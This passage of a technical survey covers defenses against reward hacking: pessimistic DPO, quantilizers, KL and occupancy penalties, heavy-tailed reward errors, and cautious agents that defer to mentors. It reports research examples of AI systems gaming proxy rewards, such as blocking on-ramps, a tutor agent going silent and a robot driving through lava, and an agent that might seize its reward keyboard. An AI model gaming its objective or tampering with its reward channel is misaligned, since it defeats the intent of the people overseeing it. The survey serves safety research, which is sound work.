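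Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO required either the probability of each recorded answer under the model that generated it or a reference policy that the data cover well. Developers often have neither. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains answers from GPT-4 and other models whose probabilities are not public.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this requirement with a method called PEPO. It has three steps:

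1. Split the preference data into several equal parts.
2. Train a DPO policy on each part, using low-rank adapters on one base model. A small shift inside the sigmoid lets each policy fit a preference with a smaller margin than DPO would require.
3. Give each answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

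Suppose two policies give three possible answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Ignoring the correction, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The combined policy favors the second answer, which both policies give a moderate probability. Rescaling over all possible answers is infeasible for a language model, so PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by the probability that policy gives the answer. In the example, it accepts half the draws on average. When the policies overlap little, it needs many more draws for each accepted answer. An approximation that works one token at a time takes less compute.

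Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite table of prompts and answers, the amount of data their method needs depends only on how well the dataset covers one good policy, as in the earlier guarantees for pessimism. Ordinary DPO needs coverage of all policies. The paper reports consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on Yi-34B.

Splitting the data among the policies makes their sampling errors independent, but each policy trains on fewer examples. Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all the data because training on less hurt performance. PEPO's policies also all start from one pretrained model, so they probably share the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues traced to pretraining.

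### Offline caution followed by online training

Many developers train offline on preferences and then continue online against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more cautious offline stage makes the online stage less safe, contrary to what one would expect.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\lambda$, where a larger value holds the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, to maximize the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models that were also trained on UltraFeedback. This average was the proxy reward, and the true score was the share of correct final answers. The *Goodhart gap* is the proxy reward minus the true score, each divided by its starting value, and the damage is the total area under the gap curve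 where the gap is above zero.

| | Low caution | Middle | High caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO weight $\lambda$ | 0.31 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| Damage from reward hacking | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that strong caution lowers the policy's *entropy*, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over fewer answers. In their account, the answers then become less varied and fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and online training exploits that disagreement faster.

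Their measurements support little of this chain. Entropy was almost the same at all three settings, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious policy gained a little entropy during online training. Its answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data. Disagreement did rise with caution, but mostly between the low and middle settings, while nearly all the extra damage came between the middle and high ones. The theory is also inconsistent. According to one proposition, entropy never rises with $\lambda$, but the result derived in its appendix proof is that entropy never falls.

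Sahoo and colleagues' main result is a perfect rank correlation between caution and damage across three settings. Three settings have only six possible orders, so noise alone would produce a perfect increasing order one time in six. They also fit a curve to the results and use it to recommend a weight of about 1.08. The curve has three free constants, so it passes through all three points, and they acknowledge that three settings are too few to establish it.

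The damage measure also has problems. The gap was negative most of the time, which by definition means that the true score had risen more than the proxy. In the low-caution run it reached about −3 million, possibly because the first measured accuracy was exactly zero. The formula would then divide by roughly 0.0000001, and a later accuracy of 36% would produce about that number. The damage total ignores negative gaps, so it would not count such an improvement. The weight of the online penalty also rose in proportion to $\lambda$, so the three runs differed in more than their offline training.

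The experiment is a good reason to repeat the test with more settings, several seeds and plain accuracy curves, but not to weaken the offline penalty. Still, it seems that keeping a policy close to a reference policy offline does not ensure that a different learned objective will score the policy's answers correctly online.

### Choosing by access and budget

| What the developer has | Suitable method | What it leaves unprotected |
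|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model, but not its weights | Best-of-$n$ with a modest $n$, scored by a pessimistic ensemble | Errors that all the reward models share |
| Weights, fixed preference data and little compute | PEPO, or DPO with early stopping | Errors inherited from the base model |
| Weights and enough compute for reinforcement learning | Four or five reward models with a variance penalty, plus a small KL penalty | Errors that all the reward models share |
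| Several base models from different pretraining runs | An ensemble with one reward model from each | Biases in the human labels |
| A budget for new labels | Label the policy's current answers, refit the reward model and continue | Mistakes the annotators keep making |
| An exact check, as in mathematics | Use the check as the reward, or to audit the ensemble | Whatever it does not check |

Building the reward models from different base models is probably the best value for a developer who can already afford an ensemble, since open models from several organizations are free to download. Their scores have to be put on a common scale before anyone takes a minimum or a variance, and the models may still share biases learned from similar text.

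A few hundred labels are more useful for testing the policy than for training a reward model, because they fall well short of Gao's threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. People can compare answers from two saved versions of the policy without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a later version that wins only 45% of the time has probably passed the peak in quality. The developer can then go back to the earlier version, even if the reward model scores the later one higher.

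## Staying close to trusted behaviour when the objective is open-ended

Most of the remedies so far assume that a learned objective is wrong because it was trained on too little data. When the task is broad, the objective can also misrepresent what people want, even where data are plentiful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the objective, which is reasonable for ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

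Pessimism does not prevent this, because a model can predict average speed correctly, which leaves nothing to penalize. The two faults differ in whether more data of the same kind would correct them. Many objectives have both, as when a reward model was trained on too few comparisons of some kinds of answer and its annotators also made systematic mistakes.

Staying close to trusted behaviour can help both when data are scarce and when the objective is wrong. When data are scarce, the model's predictions are more accurate near trusted behaviour. When the objective is wrong, it still tracks the true goal there. Laidlaw and colleagues define a *proxy* as an objective that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy produces less true reward than the trusted policy earns.

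### The case for limited optimization

Nobody can write down everything people care about, and an optimizer may sacrifice whatever the objective omits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 result that maximizing a function of only some of the things people value can be arbitrarily bad for them when resources are limited.

Trusted behavior contains some of the information missing from the objective. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, which the designer may never have thought to forbid. If an agent isn't much more likely than trusted people to take any given action, it can't cause much more harm than they do, even if the designer doesn't know in advance what the harm would be.

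Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, turned this argument into a method in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her *quantilizer* picks a random action from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, ranked by the learned objective. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under trusted behavior, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $c(a)\ge 0$ a harm that the objective omits. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$, so $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action. Therefore

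$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

With $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of trusted behaviour. If trusted drivers cause a serious accident on one trip in a million, the quantilizer causes one on at most one trip in 10,000, however badly the objective ranks the trips. It reaches that limit only if all the trusted drivers' accidents happen on the 1% of trips that the objective ranks highest. Showing with 95% confidence that the drivers' accident rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million accident-free trips.

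Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar guarantee. It can return an action only if that action is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $nD(a)$. The best of 100 draws therefore also causes at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as a single draw.

Choosing $q$ involves a tradeoff between a higher score and a tighter limit on harm. Suppose trusted actions have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cause an average hidden harm of 0.01 in the same units.

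| $q$ | Average score | Harm at most | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

If the average hidden harm were 1 instead of 0.01, the best $q$ would be about 0.8, which is close to plain imitation.

The blog post *when to use quantilization* sets out Taylor's proof that no strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. It also shows how much the argument depends on the assumption that the objective omits only harms. Trusted behaviour may have benefits that nobody recorded. For example, an agent that copies the fastest 1% of medical consultations could lose the cases in which a doctor noticed an unrelated illness. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee. If the possible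 loss is limited and the possible benefit is not, maximizing the objective can be reasonable.

Long tasks weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes ten choices separately with $q=0.01$, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become $100^{10}$ times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 100, but then the probability of each step can rise by a factor of only about 1.6 on average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

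*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a version that needs no trusted policy. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one state in 100 has a false reward, and a tenth of all states have an observed reward above a threshold of 0.9. At most a tenth of the states above the threshold then have false rewards, so their average true reward is at least 0.81. This method is unsuitable where some states are dangerous, because the agent has to visit every state first.

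### Stopping before the goals diverge

Another approach is to optimize the objective but stop when optimizing it further could be harmful. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of its discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair. Its return is the sum of these shares, weighted by the reward for each pair, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The occupancy measures possible in a given environment form a solid with flat faces.

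An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face. It then has to slide along the face, which turns its path away from the proxy's direction, and each further face turns it more. If the true reward's direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's, true return can't fall while the path stays within $90^\circ-\theta$ of the proxy's direction. Beyond that angle, return would fall under at least one possible true reward, so the rule stops the optimizer.

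With $\theta = 30^\circ$, the optimizer stops when its path is 60 degrees from the proxy's direction, where each unit of movement raises the proxy return half as much as it did at the start. With $\theta = 80^\circ$, it stops after turning only 10 degrees, which may happen at the first face it reaches.

The guarantee requires a valid upper limit on $\theta$. If the true angle is larger than this limit, the rule may give no more protection than unrestrained optimization. The rule can also end with less true reward than unrestrained optimization, so the paper recommends it mainly where avoiding the failure is essential.

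In the online discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a reader objected that the serious failures are not small approximation errors. A bounty on dead snakes tracks the number of wild snakes killed until people start farming snakes, and then the measure fails completely. One of the authors replied that the angle $\theta$ between two rewards gives every state-action pair equal weight, so rewards that agree on all ordinary behavior can still be far apart. For a proxy like the snake bounty, a realistic upper bound on $\theta$ would be close to 90 degrees, and the rule would stop optimization almost immediately.

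### Rare errors and small divergences

Language model developers usually rely on the KL penalty instead, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this was true of all the most advanced models. PPO's small updates do not limit the total distance from the trusted policy, because thousands of them can add up.

A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer limits how much the probability of any action can grow, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that growth over the policy's own actions. An action can therefore become millions of times more likely and add little to the average if it stays rare.

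*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that an optimizer can exploit a proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy if the reward is *heavy-tailed* under that policy, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

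The construction leaves most behavior unchanged and makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose a reward's errors average zero under the reference policy and exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Under the new policy, they exceed $t$ with probability $10/t$, which raises the average reward by about 15 in every row of the table.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | Largest rise at that KL if errors were normal |
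|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are heavy-tailed, tightening the KL limit only shifts the policy toward rarer and larger errors. Since the rest of its behaviour is almost unchanged, the true reward may hardly improve. If the rare actions are also harmful, the policy in the middle row takes them ten million times as often as the reference policy, whereas a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could take them at most 100 times as often.

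The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided that true quality has no upper limit. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of error a reward model has.

The experiments covered two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling). Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. In a search for inputs that Starling would score highly, the best one scored about 1.9 points above the average. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, although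 the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in reward models, which light-tailed errors alone do not explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for ordinary answers and absent for exceptional ones. Selecting for very high scores then picks ordinary answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the average true quality falls back to that of the starting policy.

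Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can also change the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### When the reference is an imitation

All these limits need a trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where that distribution would come from. In practice, developers train a model to imitate people. Although the model is close to the people it imitates and the agent stays close to the model, the agent can still be far from the people.

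Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitation model takes it 1% of the time because it can't rule it out. The divergence of the people from the model is only 0.01. If the agent copies the model exactly, its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is largest in new situations. An ideal imitator weighs many hypotheses about how people behave, favoring simple ones. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event $E$, and then pursue maximum reward. If $E$ has never happened, the data fit this hypothesis as well as the one that people will carry on as before. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it roughly a millionth as much weight as the hypothesis without the switch. An agent can therefore adopt the new behavior after $E$ with a total KL divergence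 of about $20\ln 2 \approx 14$ nats, however long it continues.

More data barely raises the safe KL limit, because a simple event that has never happened before can always happen next. The complexity of the simplest such event grows with experience, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This theory describes an ideal imitator that nobody can build. To test whether the mechanism appears in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open language model Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy for the teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, from 0 to 1, with an empty reply scored as a neutral 0.5. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because a weak one stopped mattering once the agent found a good strategy and a strong one prevented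 it from learning, so they gave the agent a total KL budget for a conversation of 256 tokens.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none of it. With a budget of 10, it moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the agent's 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% of the time with a budget of 20.

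A KL budget of 10 roughly lets the agent adopt a behavior that occurs once in 22,000 conversations under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers reply with repeated silence even that often, so the agent's divergence from the model probably stayed within 10 while its divergence from the people it was trained to imitate exceeded 10. With the same total budget, silence was at least as common in longer conversations, although the divergence per token was lower. The average divergence per token is therefore misleading for agents that run for a long time. The evidence is limited to three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller one, one of which the researchers discarded because it learned too little. The strategy was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

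Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. PEPO rescales such minimums to add up to 1. In the earlier example, where they added up to 0.5, Cohen and colleagues would leave the other half unassigned and have the agent ask a person for help in those cases. If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the agent never diverges more from the people than it does from the pessimistic imitator. Nobody yet has a practical way to train such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on a small ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.

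### Measuring distance in states

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the reference policy but change the measure of distance. Their simulated diabetes patient shows why limits on action probabilities can fail over long periods. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step looks almost the same as the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare occupancy measures, which would show the unusual glucose levels, and use the chi-squared divergence:

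$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the occupancy measures of the new and trusted policies. Across the three policies in the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million. A chi-squared limit therefore blocks the strategy of looking for ever rarer errors.

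The guarantee has a short derivation. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, and let $r$ be their correlation there. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A change of policy can shift the average of any such rescaled quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the worst case, the leftover part shifts by the full amount, so

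$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.8$, $\sqrt{\chi^2}=2$ and a proxy gain of 1.8, the true gain is at least 0.75 standard deviations. With $r=0.4$, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. Estimating $r$ only requires judging the true quality of ordinary behaviour, which is much easier than finding the angle $\theta$ over every possible state.

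Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in five settings, scoring the results with a hidden true reward. Besides traffic, they used lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, where the proxy omits some political costs; insulin dosing, where the proxy prioritizes low cost; a gridworld, where a robot earns proxy reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered; and chat, where a large reward model serves as the true reward. Higher is better in every row.

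| Setting | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

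Policies trained without a penalty did far worse than the trusted policy in every setting. Those trained with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat it in all of them, most clearly for glucose, where the usual KL penalty gave no improvement. In the pandemic setting, however, their improvement was only about a tenth of that from training on the true reward. For chat answers, measuring distance by occupancy is the same as measuring it by action distribution, because each answer is a single action. The two would differ for language model agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but none of these tests included such agents.

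The table shows each penalty at its best weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues found using the true reward. The occupancy measures are also hard to compute, so they estimated the divergence with another neural network, which can make errors.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimize directly against the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. This gives a stronger guarantee, raising the guaranteed gain from 0.75 to 0.92 in the example with $r=0.8$. But the old and new guarantees become positive at the same proxy gain, so the new one does not identify any more situations in which improvement is certain. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's method in all five of their environments. Both guarantees apply only to policies that stay within the states and actions the trusted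 policy sometimes visits.

### Useful plans that no trusted policy would produce

Any limit of this kind discourages unusual plans, including good ones. Suppose a useful plan has ten steps, and a trusted person would take each step with probability 0.1, so the whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion. A quantilizer needs a $q$ of about that size to single out plans this rare, which raises its limit on harm to ten billion times the trusted level. Longer plans need an even smaller $q$ and so have a looser limit. Cohen and colleagues accept this restriction, and expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above the human level but not the best possible.

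There may be no penalty weight $\lambda$ that makes a good new policy score higher than both the trusted policy and a harmful one. Suppose the trusted policy has a proxy return of 1, a better policy has a return of 3 at a distance of 2 from it, and a reward-hacking policy has a return of 6 at a distance of 3. The better policy outscores the trusted one only if $\lambda$ is below 1, but outscores the reward-hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

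*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a different remedy for reward hacking, tested the chi-squared penalty in four small gridworlds. For each gridworld, it trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy on the true reward, with ten random seeds. It then checked whether any weight on the penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. With one way of choosing actions, such a weight existed for every seed in one gridworld and for none in the other three. With another, it existed for six, four, three and none of the ten seeds in the four gridworlds. The comparison covers only three policies per gridworld, so another policy could still be both good and close to the trusted one.

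Even when a suitable weight exists, someone has to find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used the true reward to choose the type and strength of the occupancy penalties it compared with its own method. A user who had the true reward would not need a proxy. The paper's method corrects the proxy with feedback and does not use the true reward, so it addresses a wrong objective more directly.

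Feedback can also widen the trusted distribution. If people examine an unusual plan, approve it and start using it, it becomes part of trusted behaviour, and an agent can later choose it with little penalty. How fast the agent can improve then depends on how many plans people can examine properly and whether they can recognize harmful ones.

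## Harms that appear in no dataset

Trying an unusual plan and approving it afterwards works only if people can undo a bad result. Nobody can undo a patient's death or the collapse of a power grid, so nobody samples such outcomes on purpose. The optimizer has to avoid them even though the records may contain no examples of them.

### What a clean record can show

If every step has the same small probability $p$ of causing a serious harm, independently of the others, then the probability that $n$ steps are all harm-free is $(1-p)^n$. This is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after one million harm-free steps, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3 in a million. At that rate, ten million further steps would cause about 30 harms on average.

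When a single harm is irreversible, the chance of getting through every step without harm matters more than the average number of harms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If the chance of harm is 3 in a million per step, the chance of getting through one million steps without harm is only 5%. For a 95% chance of getting through ten million steps, the rate has to be below about 5 in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 580 million harm-free steps, 58 times as many as the agent will take.

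This calculation assumes that future steps resemble past ones. The assumption fails whenever an optimizing agent finds a new strategy, because the clean record describes the old one. A record can also be clean because the agent was not yet skilled enough to do damage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it would be very unlikely to cause a blackout. A far more capable agent could cause one while maximizing a score based on outages and simulation tests.

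Under certain conditions, an idealized agent that knows its environment will provably cause a catastrophe if it maximizes almost any fixed score for outcomes, while random or simple behavior is safe. Writing a safe score would take an impractically large number of bits of information about people's preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, but the fact that a weaker agent has caused no catastrophe does not show where that limit is.

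### Danger and opportunity look the same

When an option has no records, the penalty in a lower confidence bound divides by zero, so algorithms give the option the lowest possible value. If the invented clinic can choose between its usual tablets and two drugs that nobody there has prescribed, and values range from 0 to 1, both drugs get a value of 0.

| Option | Records | True value | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
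|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| New drug C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| New drug D | 0 | 0 (fatal) | 0 | 1 |

A pessimistic policy avoids both the fatal drug and the better one. Changing the penalty weight does not help, because any rule that uses only the counts gives the two drugs the same score. A simulated halt state has the same limitation, since it ends the rollout at the first unknown action, whether that action is harmful or beneficial.

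Only knowledge from outside the records can distinguish the two drugs. A chemist may know that C is the same compound as the tablets in a new coating, and that D blocks an enzyme that people need to breathe. A statistician may assume that risk changes gradually with the dose. Suppose a drug's risk of serious harm is at most 1% at 50 mg, the highest dose the clinic has prescribed, and the statistician assumes that each extra milligram adds at most 0.1 percentage points. The risk is then at most 2% at 60 mg and at most 26% at 300 mg. But records that stop at 50 mg cannot confirm the assumption for higher doses, and it fails if the liver clears the drug only up to some limit.

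Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that methods that are optimistic about opportunities and pessimistic about dangers all need some assumption of this kind. Their agent treats novelty itself as a warning, without trying to separate opportunities from dangers, and relies on trusted people or policies, called *mentors*, to try anything new.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

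That agent simplifies an earlier design. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can avoid new kinds of disaster even though nobody has listed them. It starts with a prior probability for each of many *world models*, which predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far, and it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent does the following:

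1. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 0.95.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of the kept models predicts. It prefers the policy for which this worst case is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every policy has a worst case of zero.

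Suppose three world models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A known route earns 0.6 in all of them. A shortcut over an old bridge earns 0.9 in the most probable model and 0.8 in the next, but in the last one the bridge collapses and the shortcut earns 0. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent keeps the two most probable models and takes the shortcut, whose worst case in those models is 0.8. With $\beta=0.98$, it keeps all three and takes the known route.

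The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program could detect within set limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although its mentor might. Here $w_E$ is the prior probability of one particular world model, which matches the true world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

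The proof relies on the absence of $E$ from the data. Until $E$ happens, every observation fits this gloomy model exactly as well as the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far, with at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to a hundredth of its starting value. If $\beta$ is high enough, the gloomy model therefore stays among the kept ones. Any policy that causes $E$ then has a worst case of zero, so the agent prefers another policy or lets the mentor choose.

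The required caution can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs $1-\beta$ to be one in a hundred million, so the agent can ignore almost none of its world models. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, which raises the probability of the true model.

The theorem applies equally to good events. A first cure for a disease is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves it to the mentor. Even the agent's thousandth step has never happened before. If the agent keeps a model in which rewards end at that step, every action there has a worst case of zero, and the mentor has to take the step.

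Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero, but they give no rate for either. The agent can do better than its mentor in familiar situations. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

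Ebtekar and Cohen average over the world models instead of searching for a worst case. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a new plan but could lose a great deal. With $L = 1{,}000$ and a familiar plan worth 0.9, it accepts a new plan worth 1 only if the chance of a permanent loss is below about one in 10,000. If its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step.

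The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, in case the mentors know a better way to act. At step $t$, it starts a mentor session with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the session lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, sessions around step one million last about 230 steps, with about 100 steps between sessions, so the mentors are still in control about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about a quarter after a billion steps.

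Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The 2020 paper gave no such rate. But the constants are large. With $L=1{,}000$, one term of their main bound is larger than any possible total shortfall until about $2\times10^{20}$ steps. With $L=10$, this lasts about 400 million steps, but the agent in the earlier example would then accept a 0.9% chance of permanent loss. Both papers analyze idealized agents and report no experiments with trained systems.

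### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Cohen and Hutter's agent can also be unsure what its reward measures. In one world model, the reward may be whatever number someone enters at a keyboard, and in another, it may reflect how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would not, because seizing the keyboard would displease the operators and so lower the reward in the second model. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

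*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of doubt to rewards that a person writes down. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through any lava it meets.

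Their robot instead asks which true rewards would have led Alice to write this function for the places she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote for each kind of terrain, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the training map. They assume

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(k\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ records the terrain along a path $\xi$, the average is over the paths a robot would take on the training map if it followed $\tilde w$, and $k$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The training map contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same paths there. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

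This uncertainty protects the robot only if it plans cautiously. Suppose the weight on a lava cell is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and a detour around the lava has a reward of −0.5. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes average reward crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst of the three weights compares −10 with −0.5 and takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on maps that were 5% lava, after training on maps with none. Their cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and received only a list of 50 numbers for each cell. Both robots did worse when Alice had defined her reward on the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.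 The cautious robot did worse because it had to use a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to explain behavior planned on the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a weighted sum of the numbers.

The zero-count problem remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot also avoids good things Alice never thought of, such as a pot of gold. They expect the solution is to ask her. The robot could learn whether an unfamiliar cell contains gold or lava by asking one question, provided that Alice recognizes what it shows her.

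### Bounding the probability of harm

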